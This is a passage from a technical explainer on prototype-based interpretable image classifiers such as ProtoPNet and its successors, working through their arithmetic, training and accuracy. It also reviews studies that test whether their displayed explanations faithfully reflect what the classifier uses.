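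Chen and colleagues say ProtoPNet avoids this mismatch because the similarity scores in its explanation are the numbers it adds up to classify the photograph. Built-in prototypes could also make some faults easier to find, because they are a fixed list that an inspector can look through in full, whereas saliency maps cover only the images the inspector opens. Rudin and colleagues imagine a mammogram classifier with a prototype of text, such as a doctor's notes or a patient's ID. An inspector who saw that prototype would know what to test. Repairing the model is harder, because deleting the prototype can leave one diagnosis with fewer prototypes than the others and bias the model. Rudin and colleagues say that replacing the prototype without retraining the model from scratch is an unsolved problem.

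Rudin disputes the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate. She says that none of the high-stakes problems she has worked on needed a black box. Her theoretical argument is that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and a large enough set of good models probably includes one that people can understand. She presents this as a suspicion, and it doesn't include a way to find that model. For photographs, the best evidence is the accuracy of networks like ProtoPNet.

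### From a photograph to a species

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species. The first part of ProtoPNet is an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches. In the smallest version, each latent patch is a list of 128 numbers between 0 and 1. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network stores ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total.

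To compare a latent patch z with a prototype p, the network computes the squared distance between the two lists and converts it into a similarity score:

d² = (z₁ − p₁)² + (z₂ − p₂)² + … + (z₁₂₈ − p₁₂₈)²

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The clay-coloured sparrow's score of 3.954 for a head of its own species then corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.019, and its score of 1.447 for a Brewer's sparrow's head to about 0.31. Spread over 128 channels, these distances amount to typical differences of 0.012 and 0.049 per channel, so the network separates the two species using differences that are small even for the worse match.

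With 49 latent patches and 2,000 prototypes, one photograph requires 98,000 comparisons. For each prototype the network keeps only the highest score anywhere in the grid:

score of prototype = the largest similarity over the 49 positions

A sparrow's head therefore counts the same in any corner of the photograph, and two heads count no more than one. The network then computes each species' logit as a weighted sum of all 2,000 scores:

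logit of species = Σ (weight × score of prototype)

For the sparrow photograph, the logit for the correct species was 27.895, while the four other species in the published diagram had logits between 4.7 and 5.7.

Chen and colleagues show more of the arithmetic for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The table compares the points for that species with those for a similar one, the red-cockaded woodpecker. The fourth row is each published total minus the sum of the three products above it.

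| Term | Red-bellied woodpecker | Red-cockaded woodpecker |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype shown | 6.499 × 1.180 = 7.669 | 2.452 × 1.046 = 2.565 |
| Second prototype shown | 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 | 2.125 × 1.091 = 2.318 |
| Third prototype shown | 3.890 × 1.108 = 4.310 | 1.945 × 1.069 = 2.079 |
| Everything else | 15.807 | 9.924 |
| Total | 32.736 | 16.886 |

The first two prototypes for the red-bellied woodpecker match the bird's head and wing. The three comparisons in the diagram account for about half of the winning species' points and about two-fifths of its rival's. The full explanation is exact but long. A peer reviewer of the paper by Chen and colleagues remarked that people probably look at fewer than ten regions when they identify something.

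The totals differ by 15.85. If they are the full logits, the softmax makes the first species e^15.85, or about 7.6 million, times as probable as the second. These odds don't measure how often the network is right, since even the best single ProtoPNets misidentify about a fifth of the birds in the test set.

### Training in three stages

In the first stage, gradient training adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, while the last layer's weights stay fixed. Those weights are 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. The Brewer's sparrow prototype with a score of 1.447 would take about 0.72 off the logit for the clay-coloured sparrow. Training therefore penalises the network when images of clay-coloured sparrows score highly on other species' prototypes.

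The training loss also includes two costs that arrange the latent patches around the prototypes:

loss = classification loss + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

cluster cost = the average, over training photographs, of the smallest d² to a prototype of the correct species

separation cost = −(the average, over training photographs, of the smallest d² to a prototype of any other species)

Suppose the closest match between a sparrow photograph and a sparrow prototype has a d² of 0.02, and the closest match with any other species' prototype has a d² of 0.31. The photograph contributes 0.02 to the average for the cluster cost and −0.31 to the average for the separation cost. Training lowers the loss by reducing the first distance and increasing the second. If a "sparrow" prototype matched a feature that finches share, such as a plain brown wing, photographs of finches would come close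 to it and raise the separation cost. The cluster cost is less strict, because it requires only one latent patch in each photograph to be near one of the ten prototypes for its species.

After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any real image. In the second stage, the training program replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training photograph of the same species. This step, called projection, allows each prototype to be illustrated with a real photograph. The earlier network for handwritten digits needed a decoder to draw its prototypes.

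Moving the prototypes could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that it doesn't for a correctly classified photograph if the prototypes move only a little, the same latent patches remain the closest matches, and the top two logits are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per species, the required gap is

2 × 10 × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far the prototypes may move. The gap is between 13.9 and 16.2 for every allowed δ. It stays near 13.9 even when the prototypes hardly move at all, so the guarantee is much more cautious than it needs to be. The proof also assumes that prototypes have zero weight for other species, whereas the first stage sets that weight to −0.5. It gives a reason to expect projection to be mostly harmless, but the accuracy of the finished network is better evidence.

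The third stage trains only the last layer's weights and adds a penalty for every non-zero weight between a prototype and another species, so most of these weights end up near zero. Without the penalty, the network could raise its score for "sparrow" because the bird doesn't look like a cardinal, which is hard for a user to judge. The weights between a prototype and its own species can change too, which is why the woodpecker's are 1.180, 1.127 and 1.108 instead of 1. Training can repeat the three stages several times.

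Some prototypes still end up on the background. Their nearest training patches usually come from several species, so a program can detect and delete them. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) lists 1,655 prototypes for one version of ProtoPNet, so this pruning presumably removed about a sixth of the original 2,000.

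Moffett, Willard, Rudin and colleagues report in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that prototype networks are highly sensitive to the settings developers choose before training, and that the large number of prototypes makes the networks hard to understand. The researchers replace the distance between the two lists of numbers with the angle between them, and say this makes the original design much less sensitive to those settings.

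### How the network draws its boxes

The software has to turn each prototype's 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores into a picture that shows the user part of a bird. To show a prototype, it runs the training photograph that the prototype came from through the network, stretches the resulting grid to 224 by 224 pixels and finds the 95th percentile of the stretched values. It draws the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above that value and cuts out what is inside. For a new photograph, it stretches the grid in the same way to make a heat map and draws a box around the area that best matches the prototype.

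The top 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel map is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a square 50 pixels wide. The box can't be much smaller than this, even though the score comes from one latent patch, whose grid cell covers only 32 by 32 pixels. If the highest values lie in two separate places, the box must cover both and everything between them. The percentile is calculated separately for each map, so even a prototype that matches nothing well gets a box.

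The network computes the logit from the scores, and the software draws the boxes afterwards, so the boxes don't affect the logit. The software places them on the assumption that each position in the grid stands for the pixels at the same place in the photograph. The boxes are therefore closer to a saliency map than to a built-in explanation, and they need testing in the same way.

### What the prototypes cost in accuracy

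Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard image classifiers from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. They compared each version with the same classifier trained on the same photographs without a prototype layer. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Underlying network | With prototypes | Without prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
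| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Prototypes made the two weakest networks more accurate and lowered the accuracy of the other four by up to 3.5 percentage points. Rudin's claim that interpretability needn't reduce accuracy holds up fairly well here, but the most accurate single network in the table has no prototypes.

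All of these photographs had been cropped around the bird, using boxes supplied with the dataset. On full photographs, the versions built on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 reached accuracies of 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, four to six points lower than on cropped ones.

Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% on cropped photographs and 80.8% on full ones. Chen and colleagues call the first figure on par with some of the best models of the time, which reached about 85%. Combining ordinary networks usually raises accuracy too, and their table doesn't give the accuracy of the same three networks combined without prototypes. The combined explanation also involves about 6,000 prototypes before pruning. On a second dataset of photographs of 196 car models, single networks lost at most 3% in accuracy, and a combination of three reached 91.4%.

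### Later designs

Two thousand prototypes is a lot to inspect, and many are redundant because different species share features such as yellow feathers. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree instead of a weighted sum, and its bird version needs only 202. At each fork in the tree, the network checks whether the photograph contains something like a given prototype, and the result determines which branch it follows. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that the tree may classify a bird entirely by features it lacks. It could call a bird a sparrow because the bird has no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings, which is also true of many other species.

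ProtoPool keeps the weighted sum but lets species share prototypes. Each species has up to ten slots, and training chooses which of 202 prototypes fills each slot. Every prototype starts with an equal probability of filling a given slot, and training shifts the probabilities until one prototype has nearly all of it. An extra loss term stops the same prototype from filling two slots of one species. If all the slots are full, each prototype serves about ten species on average.

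ProtoPool also changes the similarity score. In ProtoPNet, a prototype of plain sky can score highly because much of the photograph matches it. ProtoPool subtracts the average:

score = (largest similarity in the grid) − (average similarity over the grid)

In one example the largest similarity is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, so the score is 5.58. A sky prototype with a largest similarity of 6.10 and an average of 5 would score only 1.10. Subtracting the average should therefore favour distinctive parts of the bird, but it makes the explanation less simple because the score depends directly on every position in the grid. Changing the background could alter the score even if the best-matching latent patch stayed the same.

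With ResNet-34 as the underlying network, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on the bird photographs, above ProtoPNet's 79.5% but below the 82.7% of TesNet, a design with 2,000 prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues' claim that ProtoPool achieves the highest accuracy therefore doesn't hold for every underlying network. ProtoPool's best single result, 85.5%, came from a ResNet-50 already trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs. That result is more fairly compared with ProtoTree's 82.2%, which had the same starting point.

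*PIP-Net* (2023) addresses a different problem, the gap between what the network treats as similar and what a person would. A network with few prototypes might use the same one for the sun and a dog if that helped it classify the photographs, and the user wouldn't know what the prototype stood for. The training procedure therefore makes two altered copies of each photograph and compares the network's grids for them, so that patches a person would consider the same get the same prototype. It starts doing this before it uses any labels. The last layer has few connections and no negative weights, so a prototype can only add to a species' score.

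ProtoViT adds prototypes to vision transformers. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) describe its prototypes in *Prototype Transformer* as deformable parts in the final layer. The pieces of a deformable prototype can shift relative to one another, which suits birds because the arrangement of a head and a wing changes when the bird turns.

Yordanov and colleagues themselves use prototypes in a language model, where the word means something else. Their prototypes are lists of numbers that the model learns in training, and nothing ties them to a real example. Each layer has 32, and each prototype controls a channel that carries information between words:

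1. Each earlier word adds information to the channels in proportion to how well it matches their prototypes.
2. Each channel keeps a running average, in which older words gradually count for less.
3. The current word collects information from the channels whose prototypes match it best.

This replaces the attention operation of ordinary transformers. The largest version had a perplexity of 29.5 on new text, compared with 25.8 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

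To test whether the prototypes had clear meanings, Yordanov and colleagues gave another language model, GPT-5.1, the text that activated each one most. GPT-5.1 rated from 1 to 10 how well each prototype's main theme was separated from other themes. The prototypes averaged 6.52, compared with 5.02 for the attention heads of the ordinary transformer and 3.20 for a control. These ratings measure how easily a reader can name a theme, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

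Yordanov and colleagues' editing experiments are stronger evidence. Disrupting a prototype that seemed to stand for "female" lowered the probability of the word "women" in test sentences by up to 16.6%, but only 3.1% on average. Disrupting a neutral prototype had almost no effect. The researchers warn that some prototypes have several meanings and that their labels are approximations.

### The sum and its terms

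*This Looks Better than That* (2024), which proposes improvements to ProtoPNet, describes the original model's explanations as faithful to its predictions. This is true of the arithmetic, which anyone with the scores and weights can check. But the arithmetic doesn't show that a person can tell what each similarity score measures.

Like ProtoPNet, many ordinary networks compute each logit as an exact weighted sum, in their case of averaged feature maps. Few people would accept a list of those terms as an explanation, because nobody knows what feature map 317 stands for. ProtoPNet attaches a picture to each term, so its advantage over an ordinary network depends on how well the picture shows what the term measures.

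Rudin and colleagues accept that people may not understand how the network gets from pixels to latent patches. They argue that a person may still be able to see that the network has picked out a particular feature, and then follow a simple calculation from there. Chen and colleagues offer some support by listing the image patches closest to a prototype. For one prototype these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. Such lists rule out some misreadings, since a prototype whose closest patches are all heads is unlikely to represent wings. But they don't show whether the score depends on the colour of the head, the shape of the beak or the water behind it, because the albatross patches may share all three.

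Even someone who has the score can't recover this information from it, because the distance formula combines the differences in all channels into one number. Suppose a latent patch had only two channels, one for colour and one for texture, and the prototype was (0.5, 0.5). A patch at (0.6, 0.5) differs from it only in colour, and a patch at (0.5, 0.6) only in texture. Both have a squared distance of 0.01 and, with ε at 0.0001, a similarity of 4.605. A real latent patch has at least 128 channels, and none of them is labelled.

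## Whether prototypes show what the classifier uses

Anyone can check ProtoPNet's arithmetic, but that doesn't show whether the score for a pair of patches came from the pixels inside the box, or whether the network scored the patches as similar for a reason that a person could see. Either can be true without the other. The network may compare two birds' heads while the software draws a box around a branch, or the box may be on the head while the score depends on a detail that nobody can see.

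### Boxes in the wrong place

Because receptive fields are often wider than the photograph, a latent patch can depend on pixels far outside the box the software draws for it. ProtoPNet's training does not discourage this, because the loss depends on the highest similarity in the grid, regardless of where it occurs. If the latent patch in the top left corner learns to respond to a head in the middle of the photograph, the score is useful and the classification may be correct, but the software draws the box around the sky in the corner.

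*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) tests how well the patches displayed by ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match the pixels that determine the similarity scores. To display a patch, both programs enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the photograph, although ProtoTree first sets every score except the highest to zero. The paper also notes that ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of the receptive field but never uses it.

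For comparison, they applied two saliency methods to the similarity score instead of the logit. One multiplies SmoothGrad's averaged gradients by the input. The other, prototype relevance propagation (PRP), is a version of LRP with an extra rule for the layer that computes similarities. Both trace the score back through the network's layers, so they can attribute it to pixels anywhere in the photograph.

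Xu-Darme and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1%, up to 2% of the image, and measured

τ = (similarity after removal) / (similarity before removal)

at the original grid position. They scaled the area under the resulting curve so that 200 means the removal had no effect. The table gives the areas for patches of new photographs, where lower is better.

| Network and photographs | Stretched grid | SmoothGrad × input | PRP |
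|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG-19), cropped birds | 148 | 136 | 139 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cropped birds | 142 | 132 | 121 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cars | 176 | 141 | 136 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), full bird photographs | 190 | 164 | 130 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), cars | 181 | 168 | 142 |

The stretched grid performs worst in every row. For ProtoTree on birds, the similarity stayed at 95% of its original value on average as the supposedly crucial pixels were removed, and at 98% for the pictures of the prototypes themselves. The gaps are smaller for cropped birds, probably because the bird fills so much of the crop that even a badly placed patch covers part of it.

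The test is stricter than the display in one respect, because it considers fewer pixels. The top 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image is about 1,000 pixels, whereas ProtoPNet's box covers at least 2,500, so the box can contain the right pixels even if the top 2% misses them. But a box that large also gives the user less information about where the score came from.

### False alarms about the background

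Misplaced patches can make a network look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues used the bird dataset's outline of every bird to check where patches fell, and counted a patch as background if less than 5% of its top-ranked pixels were on the bird. When they located patches with the stretched grid, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in new photographs were background. When they used PRP, both figures were 0.5%, and only one prototype was background. Someone who relied on the stretched grid and deleted the prototypes that seemed to show branches would have removed many that responded to birds.

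The 5% threshold is lenient, since a patch with only 6% of its pixels on the bird counts as a bird patch. SmoothGrad also placed 14.5% of the patches in new photographs on the background, nearly thirty times as many as PRP did. The true share is therefore uncertain, but either figure is hard to reconcile with 51.9%.

Some networks still appear biased when the patches are placed more accurately. For ProtoPNet with VGG-19, 23.3% of patches were on the background according to the stretched grid and 16.6% according to PRP, so some of the apparent bias may well be real. Imprecise placement can also hide a network's faults. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's imprecise boxes hid its dependence on an artefact, a fault like relying on the copyright line in the horse photographs.

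### Artificial birds with known parts

Real photographs make it hard to count how often a patch and its prototype show the same part of a bird. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) instead generated 50,500 computer images of 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the program that draws the birds records where every part is. They trained ProtoPNet on these images and examined 1,000 of the patches it displayed for test images.

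Only 510 of the 1,000 patches touched a part of the bird that also appeared in the patch shown for their prototype. Another 263 touched no part, and the other 227 touched only parts missing from the prototype's patch. In 18.5% of cases, the patch covered four or five of the five parts, so it was nearly a picture of the whole bird. Patches this large inflate the 510, because a patch with four parts will share one with any prototype patch that contains at least two.

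Hesse and colleagues conclude that many of the prototypes are unlikely to mean anything to people. But the count of mismatches doesn't show why, because it relies on the displayed patches. If a beak appears beside a wing, the network may have treated the two as similar, or it may have compared two wings and the software drew one box in the wrong place. Xu-Darme and colleagues' results suggest that misplaced boxes explain some of the mismatches, but finding out how many would require placing the patches more accurately and counting again.

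The drawn birds are also simpler than photographed ones, with only five kinds of part on a plain body. This makes the count unambiguous but may lead a network to use combinations of parts that it wouldn't use on real birds. A prototype that responds to "this tail with these wings" would fail the count even if that combination were a sensible way to tell the species apart.

### Placing the patches better

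The quickest remedy is to keep the network and change the method used to draw the saliency maps. PRP and SmoothGrad need no retraining, and PRP takes only about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies of the image. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on prototype networks, describes another option, ProtoPFaith, which uses Shapley values to divide each similarity score among the pixels.

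These methods estimate which part of the image produced the similarity score, but they give up part of what made prototype networks attractive. Rudin recommended built-in explanations so that users wouldn't need to trust a post hoc method, and here a post hoc method determines which part of the image the user sees. The score itself is still exact, but the estimated location depends on the choices discussed earlier, such as the baseline for Shapley values and the propagation rules for LRP.

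A network with small receptive fields removes the need to estimate which pixels affected the result. BagNet, for example, processes small patches of an image separately and adds up their evidence for each class. Pixels outside a patch can't affect its contribution, so a box around the patch is certain to contain every pixel that did. Hesse and colleagues tested BagNet without prototypes, and it got the best overall explanation score among their 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

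They suggest that BagNet does well because its structure matches what a map of separate contributions can express. Their test also assumes that parts contribute independently, because it removes one part of the bird at a time and compares the drop in the logit with the importance the explanation assigns to that part. This favours BagNet somewhat, although it also fairly reflects how people read such maps. BagNet's limitation is that a small patch can't represent a relation between distant parts, such as a long tail on a small body.

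### A head on a stomach

Even a perfectly placed box doesn't show in what sense the image patch and the prototype are similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to people only if the network rates two patches as similar whenever a person would, and only then. They designed one experiment to challenge each half of this condition.

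To find patches that only the network considers similar, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype of a bird's head that matched the head in the photograph. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that would maximise

(average similarity to the prototype at the stomach) − (average similarity to the prototype at the head)

No colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, could change by more than 8, which is too little for a person to notice. After the change, the network still classified the species correctly, but its best match for the head prototype was now on the bird's stomach. In one example, the stomach's score was higher than the head's had been before the change.

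To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs and the five best-matching prototypes for each. They counted a photograph as a success if they could move the best match of at least one of the five prototypes to another position. The success rate was 99.5% with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This definition of success is generous, because one prototype in five is enough and the new position can be next to the old one.

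Wide receptive fields make this result harder to interpret. The latent patch over the stomach can also depend on pixels of the head, so the network may have detected the real head rather than mistaken belly feathers for one. The explanation misleads the user in both cases, but only mistaking feathers for a head is purely an error in judging similarity.

Ordinary classifiers are also vulnerable to tiny, deliberate changes to an image, and Hoffmann and colleagues call this half of their findings unsurprising. Adversarial training, which includes such altered images in the training data, reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34. It also reduced accuracy on normal photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. Few developers would accept a loss of about 20 percentage points in accuracy to get steadier explanations,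 especially if they don't expect anyone to tamper with their images.

### Compression that the pictures don't reveal

In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved all photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files, with the quality set to 20%. They left the photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. A similar difference between classes could arise without tampering if a team collects images of different classes from different sources.

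The explanations from a ProtoPNet trained on these photographs seemed good. For a compressed test photograph, it matched prototypes to patches that a person would also call similar. But when Hoffmann and colleagues gave it the uncompressed version, which looks nearly identical, the similarity scores dropped sharply. They also dropped by different factors, so different prototypes ranked highest and the explanation changed.

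| Underlying network | Accuracy, test photographs compressed as in training | Accuracy, no test photographs compressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The second column includes the 100 species whose photographs were never compressed. If the networks were still right about 80% of the time on those, they were right only about 10% to 18% of the time on the rest. The networks in the first column also beat the same designs trained on ordinary photographs, which reached 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4%, probably because they could use compression to narrow the choice to half of the species.

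Here the prototypes hide a spurious feature, the compression. A user sees two heads side by side and has no reason to suspect the compression, because it affects both patches and is nearly invisible in either. The user would be misled even if the box were in the right place. A saliency map would have had the same problem, as with blurred backgrounds, because compression covers the whole image.

Compressing each training photograph with a 50% probability largely solved the problem. The scores became much less erratic, and the networks reached 76.3%, 77.7% and 76.3% on uncompressed photographs. The largest loss compared with ordinary training was 1.9 percentage points, a tenth of the loss from adversarial training. But this remedy works only for differences that the developers already know about. A hospital that combines scans from two machines may not know how their images differ, and the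 prototypes wouldn't show the difference.

Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but don't dispute that prototypes are often useful. They point out that most people would notice if a classifier matched a bird's head to a stomach. They worry more about medical images, where a layperson may not be able to tell a wrong match from a right one.

### Recognising birds by parts of cars

If a network's prototypes looked nothing like birds, one might expect it to be bad at identifying them. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested this with ProtoViT, the vision transformer with prototypes. They trained it on the usual 200 bird species and then replaced its prototypes in three steps:

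1. Run photographs of cars through the trained network and store the latent representations of their parts.
2. Replace each bird prototype with the car part whose representation is most similar to it.
3. Retrain the last layer, which converts similarity scores into logits, to suit the new prototypes.

They also made a less conspicuous version with prototypes from 13 bird species that don't appear in the dataset. These are the accuracies on the original 200 species:

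| Vision transformer | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

A classifier that explains every bird by comparing it with parts of cars is 85.7% accurate with the best of the three transformers, only 1.5 percentage points below the original. With the smallest transformer, accuracy fell by 6.7 points. In one case, a least auklet's eye matched a car's headlight with a score of 3.23 out of a possible 4. Accuracy also depends on which car parts are chosen. When Baniecki and Biecek used car photographs for the projection step without searching for the closest parts, accuracy with CaiT-XXS-24 was only 74.5%.

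A likely explanation is that the prototypes work as landmarks. Distances to three landmarks fix a position on a flat map, whatever the landmarks are, as long as they aren't in a line. Similarities to about 2,000 prototypes can fix a position in latent space in much the same way, and the last layer then learns which positions belong to which species. For this to work, the prototypes must be well spread out, but they don't have to resemble anything in the photograph.

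Defenders of prototype networks can reply that no honest developer would do this. In an ordinary network, the prototypes come from the right species, and some of them, like the albatross heads that Chen and colleagues list, match consistent parts of the bird. The experiment leaves open whether those matches are meaningful, but it shows that accuracy isn't evidence that they are, because accuracy barely changes when the pictures stop making sense.

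Some of the car matches look reasonable. One prototype seems to pair black wings with black car doors, and another pairs orange feathers with orange paint. Baniecki and Biecek warn that concluding from this that the network compares colours is guesswork, and that people guess in the same way about ordinary prototypes, where the pictures give them less reason to doubt the guess. They also show that someone who controls a prototype network's training can make its explanations hide what triggered a prediction.

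### Consistency and stability

A few striking examples can make prototypes look better or worse than they are. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed two scores that a program can calculate for every prototype. Both scores use the bird dataset's labels for the positions of 15 parts, such as the back, breast and eyes.

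For each photograph, the program stretches the grid of similarities over the image, finds the highest point and centres a box of 72 by 72 pixels on it. It then lists the labelled parts inside the box. The scores are

consistency = the share of prototypes whose boxes contain the same part in at least 80% of the test photographs of their species

stability = the average share of test photographs in which the list of parts stays the same after the addition of random noise

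With 30 test photographs of a species, a prototype is consistent if its box contains the same body part, such as the eye, in at least 24 of them. Huang and colleagues calculated the scores for several designs with five underlying networks.

| Design | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% | 68.7–73.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% | 78.0–80.2% |
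| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5% | 55.3–62.7% | 78.4–82.0% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% | 81.4–84.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' design | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% | 82.5–86.5% |

By this measure, at least two-thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes don't stay on one part of the bird. But the measure relies on boxes placed with the same stretched grid that Xu-Darme and colleagues found unreliable. A prototype may respond to the head in every photograph and still count as inconsistent because the boxes land on different parts. ProtoTree had the worst-placed patches in the deletion test and has the lowest consistency here, so misplaced boxes may explain some of its poor score.

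Even a high score doesn't show exactly what a prototype responds to. The box covers about a tenth of the image and can hold several parts, so a consistent prototype may not be specific to any of them. More importantly, the scores depend on which part is in the box, not on which property of that part produced the similarity. The compression experiment illustrates the problem, because a prototype that matched heads in compressed photographs could be perfectly consistent even if its similarity to them depended on the compression.

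Huang and colleagues redesigned ProtoPNet to improve the scores. Part of the new design makes the deep layers preserve the layout of the shallow ones, where receptive fields are still small. For every pair of grid positions, training compares

|similarity of the pair in the deep layer − similarity of the pair in the shallow layer|

and penalises any difference above 0.1. If the head and the tail look different in the shallow layer, their positions should then stay different in the deep layer. This raised the agreement between the layers from 12.4% to 70.8% with ResNet-34, but consistency only from 67.5% to 70.6%. A simpler change, which stops prototypes from affecting the logits of other species, had raised it from 52.9% to 67.5%. The layout penalty is a sensible response to the problem of location, but a score that takes the location for granted can't show how well it worked.

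Researchers disagree about whether a prototype network's accuracy indicates how interpretable it is. Huang and colleagues find that designs with higher consistency are usually more accurate, and take this as a sign that interpretability and accuracy go together. Xu-Darme and colleagues argue against using accuracy to compare prototype networks, because it may favor more abstract features that people can't understand. Exceptions to the trend Huang and colleagues found support this caution. Five ProtoTrees combined reached 87.2% accuracy with a consistency of 16.8%, while a combination of TesNets reached 86.2% with 54.4%, although the two started from different pretrained networks. The car prototypes are a more extreme exception.

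### Recent repairs

Elhadri and colleagues searched 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and analysed 53 of them, published between 2019 and 2025. Forty-five propose or apply methods, and only three analyse existing ones. The count of analyses would be higher if the survey had included workshop papers, such as the one by Hoffmann and colleagues. Elhadri and colleagues find no agreement on how to evaluate the explanations, and report that training the same design twice can produce different prototypes. They conclude that prototype networks aren't interpretable in practice, because people can't be sure what the prototypes learned in training mean.

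Several methods try to explain in words why a patch resembles a prototype. One changes the hue, texture, shape, contrast or saturation of a photograph and measures how far each prototype's similarity score falls. If only the change of hue lowers the score, the software can tell the user that the patches match in colour. This explanation is reasonably faithful because the scores come from the network itself. However, the method changes the whole image, so it can't show where in the image the similarity lies. It would also have missed the effect of the compression unless someone had included compression among the changes.

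LucidPPN's network processes colour separately from shape and texture, so the user can see how much of a match comes from colour. Elhadri and colleagues object that shape and texture remain unexplained. Vision-language models are a less demanding option and can describe any patch in a sentence, but they base the description on the picture, not on the classifier's computation. Such a model could call a patch "a bird's head with orange and blue colouring" whether the classifier's score depended on the colours or on image compression.

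Masks can help establish whether a prototype's score comes from the highlighted part of a photograph. One method trains the network so that a prototype's map for the whole photograph resembles its map when everything outside the highlighted part is hidden. If the score came from elsewhere, hiding the rest would change the map, and training penalises that change. A related benchmark alters the background and checks whether this changes the prototype's score, which it shouldn't if the box is accurate. Outlines of the whole object, like those Xu-Darme and colleagues used, are a weaker check, because a box can lie on the bird while the score depends on the branch.

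Two designs from 2026 are mainly about duplicates. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that ordinary training pushes all the latent patches of a species towards one average, so its prototypes become near copies of each other. Earlier designs penalised similar prototypes during training. Jia and colleagues instead require the prototypes of a species to be at right angles in latent space, which makes copies impossible. For a latent patch f and prototypes u₁, u₂ and so on, the basic score for the species is

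score = (u₁·f)² + (u₂·f)² + …

where u·f means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Keeping prototypes at right angles stops them from duplicating each other, but it doesn't determine what each one represents. For example, if f = (0.6, 0.8) and the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their terms are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. Rotating both prototypes by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), changes the terms to 0.98 and 0.02, but the total is still 1. The classifier behaves identically, but the credit is split between two prototypes in the first explanation and goes almost entirely to one in the second.

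Jia and colleagues recognise this problem. They give each prototype its own weight, which removes some of the ambiguity, and add penalties that push each prototype towards a small region and different prototypes towards different regions. The user should see less repetition. But two prototypes can be at right angles, respond to different regions and still both depend on something the user can't see, so the design doesn't establish that a region resembles the prototype it matches.

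*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes before training begins. Each species gets its own few channels, and the activations of all the channels add up to 1 at every grid position, so one position can't strongly support two prototypes. The method needs only one stage of training and no extra penalties, and Carretero and colleagues report that it is more accurate than the same networks without prototypes.

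OPAL also drops the projection step, so its prototypes are directions in latent space with no corresponding training patch, and the user has to work out their meaning from the image regions that activate them. The software displays a region by rescaling the winning grid position to pixel coordinates. Carretero and colleagues describe the resulting patch as the exact evidence behind the channel's contribution. The activation comes from exactly one grid position, but if the backbone is an ordinary convolutional network, the features at that position can depend on pixels far outside the patch.

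## What people conclude from these explanations

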